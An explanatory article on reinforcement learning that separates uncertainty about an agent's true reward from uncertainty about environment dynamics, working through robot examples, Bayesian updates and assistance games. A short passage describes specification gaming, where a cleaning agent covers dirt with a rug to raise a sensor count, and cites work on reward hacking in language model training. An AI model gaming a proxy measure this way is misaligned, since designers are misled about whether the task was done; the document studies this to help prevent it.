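# Uncertainty about the true reward and uncertainty about environment dynamics

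## What can an agent be uncertain about?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents, which are programs or robots that take a series of actions and receive numerical rewards for the results. Much of its theory assumes that the reward is given and the agent must learn how the world works. When an agent works for a person, the reward function written for it may also fail to match what that person wants.

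An agent can be uncertain about the environment's dynamics (how the world responds to its actions) and about the true reward (which results its designer wants). Even if it knows both, the outcome may still depend on chance. All three can show up in a forecast of the agent's score as a spread of possible values, but they call for different behaviour. For example, an agent can find out whether a door is locked by trying the handle, but that won't tell it whether it is allowed in.

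### States, actions and rewards

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) describe in their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each possible next state s′. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each combination of state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

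An agent that follows a policy produces a path of states, actions and rewards. The return of the path is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 that comes two steps from now counts as 4.05, and at γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the paths that the dynamics and the policy could produce. If the agent knows T and R, finding the policy with the highest value requires only computation, though that computation may be very hard.

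*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the same model with a fixed number of steps, and calls a decision process without its reward a *world model*. R and T can change separately. For a delivery robot, R may change when it gets a new owner, even though the streets are the same, and T changes when a street closes, even if the owner still wants the same things.

### Learning from evidence

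An agent that does not know T or R needs some way to represent partial knowledge of them. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown before any evidence. It also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of each observation if a given value were correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one, which gives the posterior.

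*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses a biased coin to illustrate what a posterior can and cannot do. Suppose every bias is equally likely at the start. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the posterior for the chance of heads has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.014. The agent then knows the coin's bias very well, but it can predict the next flip hardly any better than it could after 10 flips.

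An agent can learn dynamics in much the same way. For each state and action, it counts how often each next state followed, starting with a few imaginary counts that represent the prior. Its predicted probability for a next state is that state's share of the counts.

### Noise, dynamics and reward

The two kinds of uncertainty in the coin example have standard names. Uncertainty about the coin's bias is *epistemic*, from the Greek for knowledge, and the randomness of each flip is *aleatoric*, from the Latin for dice. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) illustrates the same distinction with arcade games. A designer who does not know which game the agent will play has epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics. If the game is Tetris, the shape of the next piece is aleatoric, because it is random even to someone who knows the game perfectly.

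For an agent with a designer, this pair of terms needs one more division:

- *Outcome noise* is the randomness that remains when the agent knows both the dynamics and the reward. It is the aleatoric part.
- *Dynamics uncertainty* is the agent's ignorance of the transition probabilities T. Observing transitions reduces it.
- *Reward uncertainty* is the agent's ignorance of the *true reward*, the scoring of states and actions that matches what the designer wants. Further evidence about the designer's wishes reduces it.

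Uncertainty about dynamics and uncertainty about reward are both epistemic, so a method that only separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty does not distinguish them. In much of the technical literature this problem does not arise, because the reward is fixed in advance. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that most Bayesian work with explicit models of the environment assumes a known reward function, on the grounds that domain knowledge settles the reward while dynamics are hard to specify beforehand. Where their survey does allow unknown rewards, the agent learns them by taking actions, observing the numerical rewards and updating its beliefs. An unknown reward of this kind is one more feature of the environment that the agent can observe.

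Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, define both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on the predicted reward. They advise that exploring noisy regions is unlikely to be useful, while exploring regions of high epistemic uncertainty may well be. This is good advice as long as exploration removes the epistemic uncertainty, but their framework has no separate category for epistemic uncertainty that exploration would leave unchanged.

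*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes variation in a policy's return from uncertainty about its value, which is the expected return. With known dynamics, the return still varies from run to run, but the value is a single number because taking the expectation averages out the noise. With uncertain dynamics, the value is also uncertain, and that uncertainty vanishes as transition data accumulate. Luis and colleagues point out that an agent mixes both sources when it simulates its future by drawing next states from its posterior. The spread of the simulated returns then doesn't show how much each source contributes.

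### The true reward and the designed one

Reward uncertainty matters because an agent is given a *designed reward* (or proxy reward), the function that the designer wrote down, and cannot read the true reward from it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a small simulated room where the two rewards differ. The designed reward imitates a cheap sensor and counts the cells that do not read as dirty. The true reward is given only when dirt goes into the bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt one unit at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. Both raise the count, but the rug takes less work. An agent that sees only the count therefore has no reason to use the bin, even though the map is the same in every episode.

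In that room the designer's measure is wrong from the start, but a measure can also work well until circumstances change. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, an engineer, Alice, expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that sends it quickly to a target and keeps it off the grass where possible. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. Its terrain classifier returns a meaningless reading, the reward function turns this into an arbitrary number, and the robot may drive straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the designed reward as evidence about the true reward.

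The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same two-layered structure in the training of current language models. Developers have an objective in mind that no one observes directly, and training optimises a stand-in made from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check answers. The survey calls the stand-in misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective.

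Learning more about the environment does not correct an error about the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) represents the true reward and the true environment as two random variables, both initially unknown to the agent. The agent then learns the environment completely and maximises a proxy reward. Under the conditions of the paper's theorems, it does worse by the true reward than a policy chosen with no information about either variable. It is debatable whether real systems meet those conditions, but the set-up alone shows that an agent can have no uncertainty about the dynamics and still pursue the wrong objective.

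### Ten trips

This example distinguishes the three sources of spread. A robot makes ten trips for its designer, and rewards are not discounted. A known route yields a true reward of 5 per trip. Three other routes are available, and the robot predicts that a first trip on any of them will yield 0 or 9 with equal probability, so the mean and standard deviation are both 4.5.

On the noisy route, the value of a trip varies randomly from trip to trip, and the robot knows the exact odds. On the bridge route, the bridge is either permanently sound, so every trip is worth 9, or permanently broken, so every trip is worth 0. On the flower-bed route, the robot knows what will physically happen. Every trip is worth 9 if the designer does not mind the robot crossing the flower bed, and 0 if the designer does. Crossing does not reveal which is true, because everything the robot can sense is the same in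 both cases.

The known route brings in 50 over ten trips. The noisy route brings in 10 × 4.5 = 45 on average, and a lucky first trip doesn't make the next one any better on average, so the robot should decline the noisy route.

Crossing the bridge on all ten trips, whatever the robot finds, also averages 45. But the robot can cross once and then choose. If the bridge is sound, which happens half the time, the robot keeps crossing and collects 90 in all. Otherwise it gets 0 on the first trip and takes the known route for the other nine, for a total of 45. The average is 67.5. The first crossing earns half a point less in expectation than the known route (4.5 against 5), but the robot learns which route to take on the nine later trips. If only one trip remained, the robot couldn't use what it learned and should stay on the known route.

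Always crossing the flower bed again averages 45. Crossing once and then reconsidering does not help here, because the robot learns nothing from crossing. Suppose the robot can instead ask the designer whether it may cross, which reduces its total by 1. Half the time it learns that it may, and collects 90. Otherwise it keeps to the known route and collects 50. The average is 70, or 69 after subtracting 1 for asking.

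The table gives each plan's expected total, assuming the designer can say what they want but knows nothing about the bridge.

| Plan for the ten trips | Noisy route | Bridge | Flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known route only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The other route every time | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| The other route once, then the better choice | 49.5 | 67.5 | 49.5 |
| Ask first (cost 1), then the best plan | 49 | 66.5 | 69 |

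The forecast for the first trip is the same in all three cases, but the robot should decline the noisy route, try the bridge and ask about the flower bed. A robot that kept only the forecast's mean and standard deviation would lose the information it needs to choose between these actions.

Forecasting all ten trips at once can be used to distinguish the noisy route from the other two, but not the bridge from the flower bed. If the robot stays on the noisy route, good and bad trips partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is about 14. For both the bridge and the flower bed, the total is either 0 or 90, with a standard deviation of 45. In the terms of Luis and colleagues, the noisy route has a known value and random returns, while the other two have uncertain values.

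Uncertainty about dynamics and uncertainty about the true reward differ in the likelihood term of Bayes' rule. A payoff of 9 on the bridge has probability 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it is broken, so after one crossing the robot goes from thinking the two equally likely to knowing which is true. When the robot crosses the flower bed, it observes that it has arrived and that some flowers are flat. This observation has probability 1 whether or not the designer minds flattened flowers, so the posterior equals the prior, even after a thousand crossings.

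### Where the information can come from

The example suggests sorting uncertainties by where the agent can get information about them. If what the agent observes after acting depends on the unknown, it may be worth trying an action to learn more. If only a person's words or behavior depend on the unknown, the agent has to learn about it from that person. If nothing available before the decision depends on it, the agent can only choose whether to accept the risk.

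Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a version of this for prediction problems, using a counterexample to the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. A learner could sample from two sites. All its training data come from one, where labels are coin flips independent of a hidden fair bit. At the other, the target site, the label equals the bit. After a million training examples, the learner's prediction of the target label is still fifty-fifty, but a single sample from the target site would reveal the label. Young concludes that reducibility is a property of an uncertainty paired with a way of acquiring data.

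The flower bed has this structure if "more data" means more of what the robot sees on its own trips. But a robot that never leaves the known route learns nothing about the bridge either, so the comparison depends on which trips the robot makes. In intermediate cases, a small fraction η of the data comes from the informative site, and Young shows that the number of samples needed then grows as 1/η. If the designer looks out of the window at one crossing in a hundred, and objects if they mind, the robot can learn about the flower bed by crossing it, but there is about a 90% chance that the designer never looks during ten crossings.

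Whether the uncertainty is about dynamics or reward therefore does not by itself determine what the agent should do. If the designer knows the state of the bridge, asking about it yields 69, which is better than trying it. If the designer watches the flower bed and objects immediately after the first bad crossing, trying it yields 67.5, just as on the bridge. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a system for language assistants that represents the user's hidden intent separately from the transitions of the outside world. The assistant asks a question only when the expected value of acting on the answer, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds that of acting at once. When users can easily correct it afterwards, it often calculates that a question would add nothing.

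Research on "monitored" decision processes studies agents that see their reward only some of the time. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the environment always generates a reward but a monitor may hide it, as when a human supervisor who gives the rewards leaves the room. The task stays the same, but the agent can no longer see how well it is doing. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) adds actions that let the agent see the reward again but carry a penalty, such as pressing a button to switch monitoring on or asking an expert.

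Whether the noisy route's payoffs are random depends on what information the robot has. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unambiguous only within a chosen model. If the payoffs follow the timetable of a level crossing, for example, a robot that has the timetable can predict them exactly.

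The criterion therefore separates reward uncertainty from dynamics uncertainty only to the extent that information about the two comes through different channels. Later sections examine how often it does, beginning with the mathematics.

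## Why does reward uncertainty behave differently from dynamics uncertainty?

The value of a policy is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. The dynamics determine those weights through products of many probabilities. An agent can therefore average over its beliefs about the reward before it plans, but it usually can't do the same with its beliefs about the dynamics.

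### Value as rewards times visits

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a policy by its visitation frequencies. To find f(s, a), take the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, multiply it by γᵗ, and add up the results over all steps. The value of the policy is then

value = Σₜ γᵗ · Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) · f(s, a)

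The middle expression is the expected return written out, and the last one swaps the order of the two sums. If r lists the rewards and f lists the frequencies, the value is the dot product r·f.

Suppose the robot crosses the flower bed on four of its ten undiscounted trips and takes the known route on the other six. With these frequencies, its value is 4x + 6 × 5, where x is the true reward for a crossing.

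The state-visit frequencies depend on the starting state, the dynamics, the policy and the discount factor, but not on the reward, so the value of a fixed policy is linear in reward. If the agent averages two reward functions, the policy's value under the average is the average of its values under each. A state that the policy never visits has a frequency of zero, so uncertainty about its reward doesn't affect the policy's value.

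### Planning with the mean reward

Suppose the agent knows the dynamics and has a posterior over reward functions with mean r̄. The expected value of a policy is

E[r·f] = E[r]·f = r̄·f

This is the value the policy would have if r̄ were the true reward. This holds for every policy, so the agent ranks and chooses policies as it would if it were certain of r̄.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this linearity in a proof about Bayesian regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for each possible reward, averaged over the posterior. The average value of those best policies doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the policy that is best for the mean reward has the least regret.

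Linearity also makes the learning problem easier. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can predict the reward behind new behaviour. Their training loss is the squared error, and the prediction that minimises expected squared error is the posterior mean. An agent that maximises expected return and gets no further evidence needs nothing else from the posterior. (Taking the mean does assume that the candidate rewards share a scale, which reward functions don't naturally have.)

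In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) say it is well known that an agent in a Markov decision process can replace a distribution over rewards with its mean. But they point out that the argument assumes the agent can learn nothing more about its reward.

The assumption enters when f moves outside the expectation, which requires the frequencies to be the same for every candidate reward. If the agent observes something that depends on the true reward and still has decisions to make, its later actions can depend on that reward too. Its expected value is then

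E[r·f] = r̄·f̄ + Σₛ,ₐ Cov(R(s, a), f(s, a))

where f̄ is the average of f over the posterior. The covariance terms measure how far the agent manages to take actions more often when they are worth more.

In the flower-bed example, where a crossing is worth either 9 or 0, a robot that asks first will cross ten times or not at all, averaging 5 crossings and 5 trips on the known route. Multiplying the averages gives 4.5 × 5 + 5 × 5 = 47.5. The covariance adds 22.5, because the robot crosses only when crossing is worth 9, and the total is 70 before subtracting any penalty for asking. A robot that had already replaced its belief with certainty that a crossing is worth 4.5 would assign no value to the answer and would never accept a penalty to get it.

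The result also depends on maximising *expected* return. Regan and Boutilier study a different objective for cases where the user can give only bounds on the rewards. Their agent minimises its maximum regret, which is its largest possible shortfall under any reward within the bounds. If the flower-bed robot can't ask, never crossing in ten trips has a maximum regret of 40, because the robot would miss out on 40 if crossing were allowed. Always crossing has a maximum regret of 50. Crossing on four of the ten trips gives the lowest maximum regret, 24. An agent that maximises expected return would never cross, because the expected return per trip is 4.5 for crossing and 5 for not crossing.

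### Why the mean dynamics are not enough

Consider a state that pays 1 per step. After each step the agent stays there with probability p, and otherwise the task ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9·p·V, so

V = 1 / (1 − 0.9p)

If p is 0, the agent collects one reward and the value is 1. If p is 1, the rewards never stop and the value is 10. An agent that thinks these two cases equally likely should expect a value of (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. But if it averages p to 0.5 before computing the value, it gets 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

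The table compares this with a version where p is known to be 0.5 and the reward per step is either 0 or 2.

| What the agent doesn't know | Value in the two equally likely cases | Average of the values | Value at the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether p is 0 or 1 (reward is 1) | 1 or 10 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Whether the reward is 0 or 2 (p is 0.5) | 0 or 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The difference comes from the powers of p. The value is 1 + 0.9p + 0.81p² + …, because the agent must stay once to collect the second reward, twice to collect the third, and so on. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, p² and all higher powers also average 0.5. Replacing p with its average instead gives 0.25 for p² and 0.125 for p³, so the later rewards add almost nothing to the value. An agent that uses p = 0.5 plans as if each step were a new coin flip, but under its actual beliefs, if it stays once, it will always stay.

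This error can change a decision. Suppose the agent can either enter the state or take a guaranteed payment of 3. It takes the payment if it plans with the average p, but enters the state if it averages the values. The agent makes only one decision, at the start, so neither a chance to learn nor an attitude to risk explains the difference.

The single value of p that gives the correct answer of 5.5 is about 0.91, not 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would be about 0.67. So even in this small example, the value of p that can replace the agent's uncertainty depends on the discount factor. For a fixed policy, the agent can always average the visitation frequencies over its beliefs about the dynamics, but it generally can't get those averages by planning with the mean transition probabilities.

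### When the gap closes

The gap comes from multiplying an unknown by itself or by a related unknown. Suppose a robot must pass two gates, each equally likely to be permanently open or permanently locked. If the gates are independent, its chance of getting through is ½ × ½ = ¼, which is also what the mean dynamics give. If one switch controls both gates, the chance is ½, but the mean dynamics still give ¼.

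In their work on value distributions, Luis and colleagues write that an unknown transition probability and the unknown value of the next state are usually correlated. The correlation disappears if the agent never visits a state twice in one episode and its posteriors for the transitions from different states are independent. The mean value then equals the value under the mean dynamics, as Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) note in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*.

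They consider the ban on repeat visits a mild restriction because giving each state a separate copy for every time step satisfies it. But if the real transition probabilities stay the same over time, all the copies of a state share the same unknown, so their posteriors aren't independent. Treating them as independent in the example above gives 1.8 again. Copying the states closes the gap only if the agent believes that each step has its own, unrelated probability.

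The gap also shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose the agent starts with all values of p equally likely, then sees the state continue 50 times out of 100. The average value is now about 1.83, compared with 1.82 at the mean of p, while the standard deviation of the value is still about 0.15. In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (2004), Mannor, Simester and colleagues find the same pattern in general when the estimated model is close to the true one. The bias from using estimated dynamics is usually much smaller than the standard deviation, so they don't think the bias is worth correcting.

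The remaining spread can matter considerably in practice. Mannor and colleagues used records of more than 160 million transactions to model a mail-order firm's decisions about which customers to send catalogues to. They split the data into segments and used each one to estimate the long-run profit per customer. With about 1.5 million transactions per segment, the estimates had a standard deviation of $0.28, around 5% of the overall figure of $5.88. Chance variation in individual purchases mostly averages out over so many customers, but an error in the estimated model affects all of them.

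The formula for the bias also has a term for correlated errors in the reward and the dynamics, but none for errors in the reward alone. Correlated errors arise easily when the reward depends on where the agent ends up. In the bridge example, the robot gets a reward of 9 if it gets across. If the designer's reward function instead gives the average reward for *trying* to cross, it already includes the probability that the bridge is sound, so uncertainty about the bridge looks like uncertainty about the reward. Giving the 9 only when the robot reaches the far side keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate.

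### How the uncertainty adds up over time

To know how uncertain it is about a policy's value, an agent has to combine its uncertainties about many states. The Bellman equation does this for the value itself: the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived a similar equation for the posterior variance of the value. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, it is

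U(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ π(a′ | s′) · E[T(s′ | s, a)] · U(s′, a′)

Here π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the policy takes action a′ in state s′. The local term ν is the uncertainty that arises at the present step, and the sum carries back the uncertainty from later steps. The local term has a reward part and a transition part:

ν(s, a) = Var[R(s, a)] + Q²ₘₐₓ · Σₛ′ Var[T(s′ | s, a)] / E[T(s′ | s, a)]

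All means and variances are taken over the agent's posterior. The reward part is the variance of the action's average reward. The transition part is the agent's uncertainty about each transition probability, multiplied by the square of Qₘₐₓ, an upper limit on the size of any value in the task. Outcome noise adds nothing to ν, because the variance of T is zero when the agent knows the transition probabilities exactly.

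U is an upper bound on the variance, and its transition part can be very loose. For a single trip, the bridge and the flower bed both have a variance of 4.5² = 20.25. The reward part equals this variance for the flower bed, but the transition part is 81 for the bridge, even with Qₘₐₓ set to 9, the smallest number that covers the possible payoffs. Both parts are zero for the noisy route.

The equation is linear in ν, so an agent can solve it separately for the reward and transition parts of ν, and the two solutions sum to the full bound. The agent can therefore track reward uncertainty and dynamics uncertainty separately, but it can't recover them if it keeps only the total.

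O'Donoghue and colleagues propagate variances because the variances of independent quantities add, whereas standard deviations do not. They compare two actions in a task with known transitions and unknown rewards. One action leads to a single reward and the other to a chain of ten smaller rewards with the same total uncertainty, so their equation assigns both the same variance. A common alternative gives the agent an exploration bonus at each state proportional to the standard deviation there, which overstates the chain's uncertainty by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. In their simulations, the agent with these bonuses took much longer than the agent using their equation to discover that the single reward was better. Both agents could see the rewards they received, an assumption Regan and Boutilier call "a convenient fiction" for most tasks where the reward represents a user's preferences.

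### From a bound to an exact equation

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* replaces the bound with an equation for the variance itself. With unknown rewards, it reads

U(s) = Var[Σₐ π(a | s) · R(s, a)] + γ² · (w(s) − g(s)) + γ² · Σₐ,ₛ′ π(a | s) · E[T(s′ | s, a)] · U(s′)

The reward part is again the agent's uncertainty about the immediate reward. The term w comes from a tighter bound that Zhou and colleagues published in 2020. It measures how much the agent's uncertainty about the transitions makes the expected value of the next state vary, using the agent's mean estimate of each next state's value. Unlike the term with Qₘₐₓ, it is small when all the possible next states have similar values.

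Luis and colleagues added the correction g. Suppose a fair coin sends a robot to one of two gardens. The robot knows the coin is fair but is unsure what each garden is worth. Its beliefs about the two gardens are independent, and each has a variance of 4. Before the flip, the value is the average of the two unknowns, and its variance is only 2 because errors about the two gardens partly cancel. The earlier equations carry back the average of the two variances, which is 4, and g removes the extra 2.

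In this example the robot knows the dynamics perfectly and is uncertain only about the reward, yet g is not zero. So w − g also depends on reward uncertainty, while w measures only dynamics uncertainty and is zero when the agent knows the transition probabilities. The correction g depends on everything the agent doesn't know about the next states' values, combined with the randomness in reaching those states. It is zero if the agent already knows those values, or if the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

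Luis and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a small process that has two unknown transition probabilities. The true variance at the starting state is 15.7, while the bound from Zhou and colleagues is 21.3, about 36% too high. Luis and colleagues also tested their exact equation on a grid where the agent receives small penalties for many steps before it finds a reward in the far corner. An agent that explored using this equation had the lowest total regret at every grid size.

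The equation is exact under four assumptions:

- The agent never visits the same state twice in an episode.
- Its beliefs about the transitions from different states are independent.
- Its beliefs about the rewards in different states are independent.
- Its beliefs about the reward and the transitions for any one state and action are independent.

The assumption that beliefs about rewards in different states are independent is hard to justify when the unknown is what a designer wants. If the designer minds the robot crossing the flower bed, they mind it on every trip. If each of the ten crossings has its own state and the beliefs about their rewards are independent, the total variance is 10 × 20.25 = 202.5 and the standard deviation is about 14. This is the figure for the noisy route, but the correct figure here is 45. Under this assumption, the equation can therefore greatly understate uncertainty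 about a preference that applies in many places.

The assumptions about dynamics often fail too. Common priors over transitions allow the agent to return to a state, and neural networks generalise from one state to another, so the agent's beliefs about different states are correlated. The calculated variance can then be negative, so Luis and colleagues usually set negative local terms to zero. The method still had the lowest regret in a seven-room environment where the agent could revisit states. A longer follow-up, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), identifies further problems with neural networks and uses an approximation instead.

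### When reward uncertainty changes nothing

When an agent is not averse to risk and cannot learn more before it acts, only the mean reward affects its choice, so it has no use for its uncertainty about the reward, even if it can calculate that uncertainty exactly. Uncertainty about the dynamics can still affect this agent's choice, as in the decision between entering the state and taking the payment of 3.

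Suppose three robots know the dynamics, maximise expected return and can't ask the designer anything. The first is certain that crossing the flower bed is worth 4.5. The second thinks it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 9, and the third thinks it is equally likely to be worth −991 or 1,000. The expected value of crossing is 4.5 for each robot, so all three stay on the known route, which is worth 5. If every value for the flower bed rises by 1, the expected value becomes 5.5 and all three robots cross on all ten trips, including the one that thinks there is an even chance that each crossing is worth −990.

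## How can a Bayesian model keep the two apart?

An agent that can still learn before it acts has to know which unknown each observation bears on. In a Bayesian model, the likelihood determines this by assigning each observation a probability under every combination of reward and dynamics.

In a Bayes-adaptive decision process, the agent learns about both the reward and the dynamics from the results of its own actions. In an assistance game, it learns about the reward from a person's behaviour. Research on whether an agent can steer what it learns about its own reward helps explain why a reward can be a fact about the world without being part of the dynamics.

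### Beliefs as part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive decision process is a Markov decision process whose state also records what the agent has learned. When the reward is known and the dynamics are unknown, the state records the transition counts φ(s, a, s′), including imaginary ones from the prior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the physical state and the counts together a *hyper-state*. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express beliefs about a set of probabilities that sum to one.

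Suppose a robot tries to drive up a ramp. It may reach the top, stay where it is or slide back. The robot starts with one imaginary count for each result, (1, 1, 1), so it gives each a probability of 1/3. If it then reaches the top, the counts become (2, 1, 1) and the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Once the agent knows the next state, it also knows the next counts. The best achievable value therefore satisfies a Bellman equation over hyper-states:

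V(s, φ) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, φ) · V(s′, φ′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, a, φ) is the count for (s, a, s′) divided by the total count for s and a, and φ′ is φ with one added to the count for (s, a, s′).

The agent predicts each step with its mean transition probabilities, but this differs from the mistake of planning with the mean dynamics because the value on the right-hand side uses the *updated* counts. In the state that gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability p, an agent that starts with all values of p equally likely gives the first continuation a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3 and the third 3/4, because each continuation is evidence that p is high. With a discount factor of 0.9, the resulting value is 2.56, which is the correct average over p. An agent that kept p at 1/2 would calculate 1.82.

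An agent that maximises V needs no separate rule for exploration. Trying an action changes the counts, the counts affect later choices, and V already includes the extra reward from choosing better. Computing V exactly is difficult because, if any state can follow any other, the number of reachable hyper-states is multiplied by the number of physical states at every step. With ten physical states, there are 100,000 reachable hyper-states after five steps, so practical methods use approximations.

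When the reward is also unknown, the hyper-state includes beliefs about it too. Suppose the agent's belief about an action's average reward is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and each observed reward r varies around that average with a known variance σ². After one observation,

new variance = 1 / (1/v + 1/σ²)

new mean = new variance × (m/v + r/σ²)

If m is 5 and both variances are 4, a reward of 9 moves the mean to 7 and reduces the variance of the belief to 2. The variance of the next reward around its average is still 4, because it comes from outcome noise. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also describe a version in which σ² is unknown. In that version, the agent first updates its belief about the noise, then uses the result to update the mean.

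### One step, two updates

Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, which first appeared in 1999, derive both updates from a single belief over complete decision processes. Each step gives the agent a state, an action, a reward and a next state. For a candidate process M, Bayes' rule gives

P(M | s, a, r, s′) ∝ P(s′ | s, a, M) · P(r | s, a, M) · P(M)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the formula leaves out the rescaling. The first term on the right contains only the transition parameters of M, and the second only its reward parameters. If the two sets of parameters are independent in the prior, they are also independent in the posterior, and Dearden and colleagues prove that this holds after any number of steps. The agent can then keep one small belief about transitions and another about rewards for each state and action, and update them separately.

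In theory, this keeps the two unknowns separate, but the reward update treats each number the agent receives as a sample of the true reward, an assumption that is false if the number comes from a designed reward.

Suppose the designer, thinking only of speed, wrote a function that gives a reward of 9 for every trip across the flower bed. The robot starts with a normal belief about the true reward for crossing, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, and assumes a noise variance of 1. After 100 crossings that each display a 9, its mean is 9.0 and its standard deviation is 0.1. The robot is now almost certain that the designer approves, but the display would have read 9 even if the designer hated these crossings. The only evidence about the designer's wishes was their decision to write this function, and the robot had that evidence before it set off. Inverse reward design, the subject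 of the next section, gives that decision its own likelihood.

Leaving the reward signal out of the update avoids this error, but then the agent may learn nothing about the reward. Lee, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty*, use one hidden variable, φ, for everything unknown about the transitions and the reward. (Their φ is the unknown itself, whereas the counts above describe a belief about it.) Their agent updates its belief b using only the transitions:

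b′(φ) ∝ b(φ) · P(s′ | s, a, φ)

When a Bayesian agent represents both unknowns with a single variable φ, it depends on its prior to keep them apart. Suppose φ combines the state of a kitchen floor (slippery or dry) with the drink the user wants (tea or coffee). If the agent's prior treats the two as unrelated, slipping changes its belief about the floor but not about the drink, however often it slips. If its prior links tea drinkers with slippery floors, every slip also makes it more confident that the user wants tea.

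In Lee and colleagues' tests, an agent that kept a whole belief did much better than one that kept only a single best guess on tasks where the agents had to gather information deliberately. The two did about equally well on tasks where they would get the evidence anyway.

### A reward that only the person knows

In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game with dynamics T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) and a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ is the robot's. The reward parameter θ is set before the first step and never changes.

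Both players see the state and each other's actions. Both also receive the reward, but the definition allows the robot's policy to depend only on past states and actions. The robot therefore can't do what the Bayes-adaptive agent does and read θ off its own rewards. With known dynamics, its evidence about θ is the person's behaviour:

P(θ | h, aᴴ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · P(θ | h)

Here h is the history so far, and πᴴ is the robot's model of how a person with reward θ acts. The robot maximises expected return under the person's reward function. If it learns that someone wants coffee, it should fetch them some without adopting coffee as a goal of its own.

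Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the update with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects the person to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If the person makes two staples, the robot's posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The robot will get no more evidence, so it can plan with the mean. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

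The same two staples can support a different conclusion about θ under a different πᴴ. A person who ignores the robot and maximises the value of their own two items makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. For someone with θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. If they make two staples, the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If they make one of each, and the robot interprets this as a sign of mild preferences, it makes the mixed batch, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on their own items but gains them 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

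### Solving the game

Because the robot can't see θ, the game is equivalent to a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state, here the pair (s, θ), is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two players can act optimally using the current state and the robot's belief about θ, without any other record of the past.

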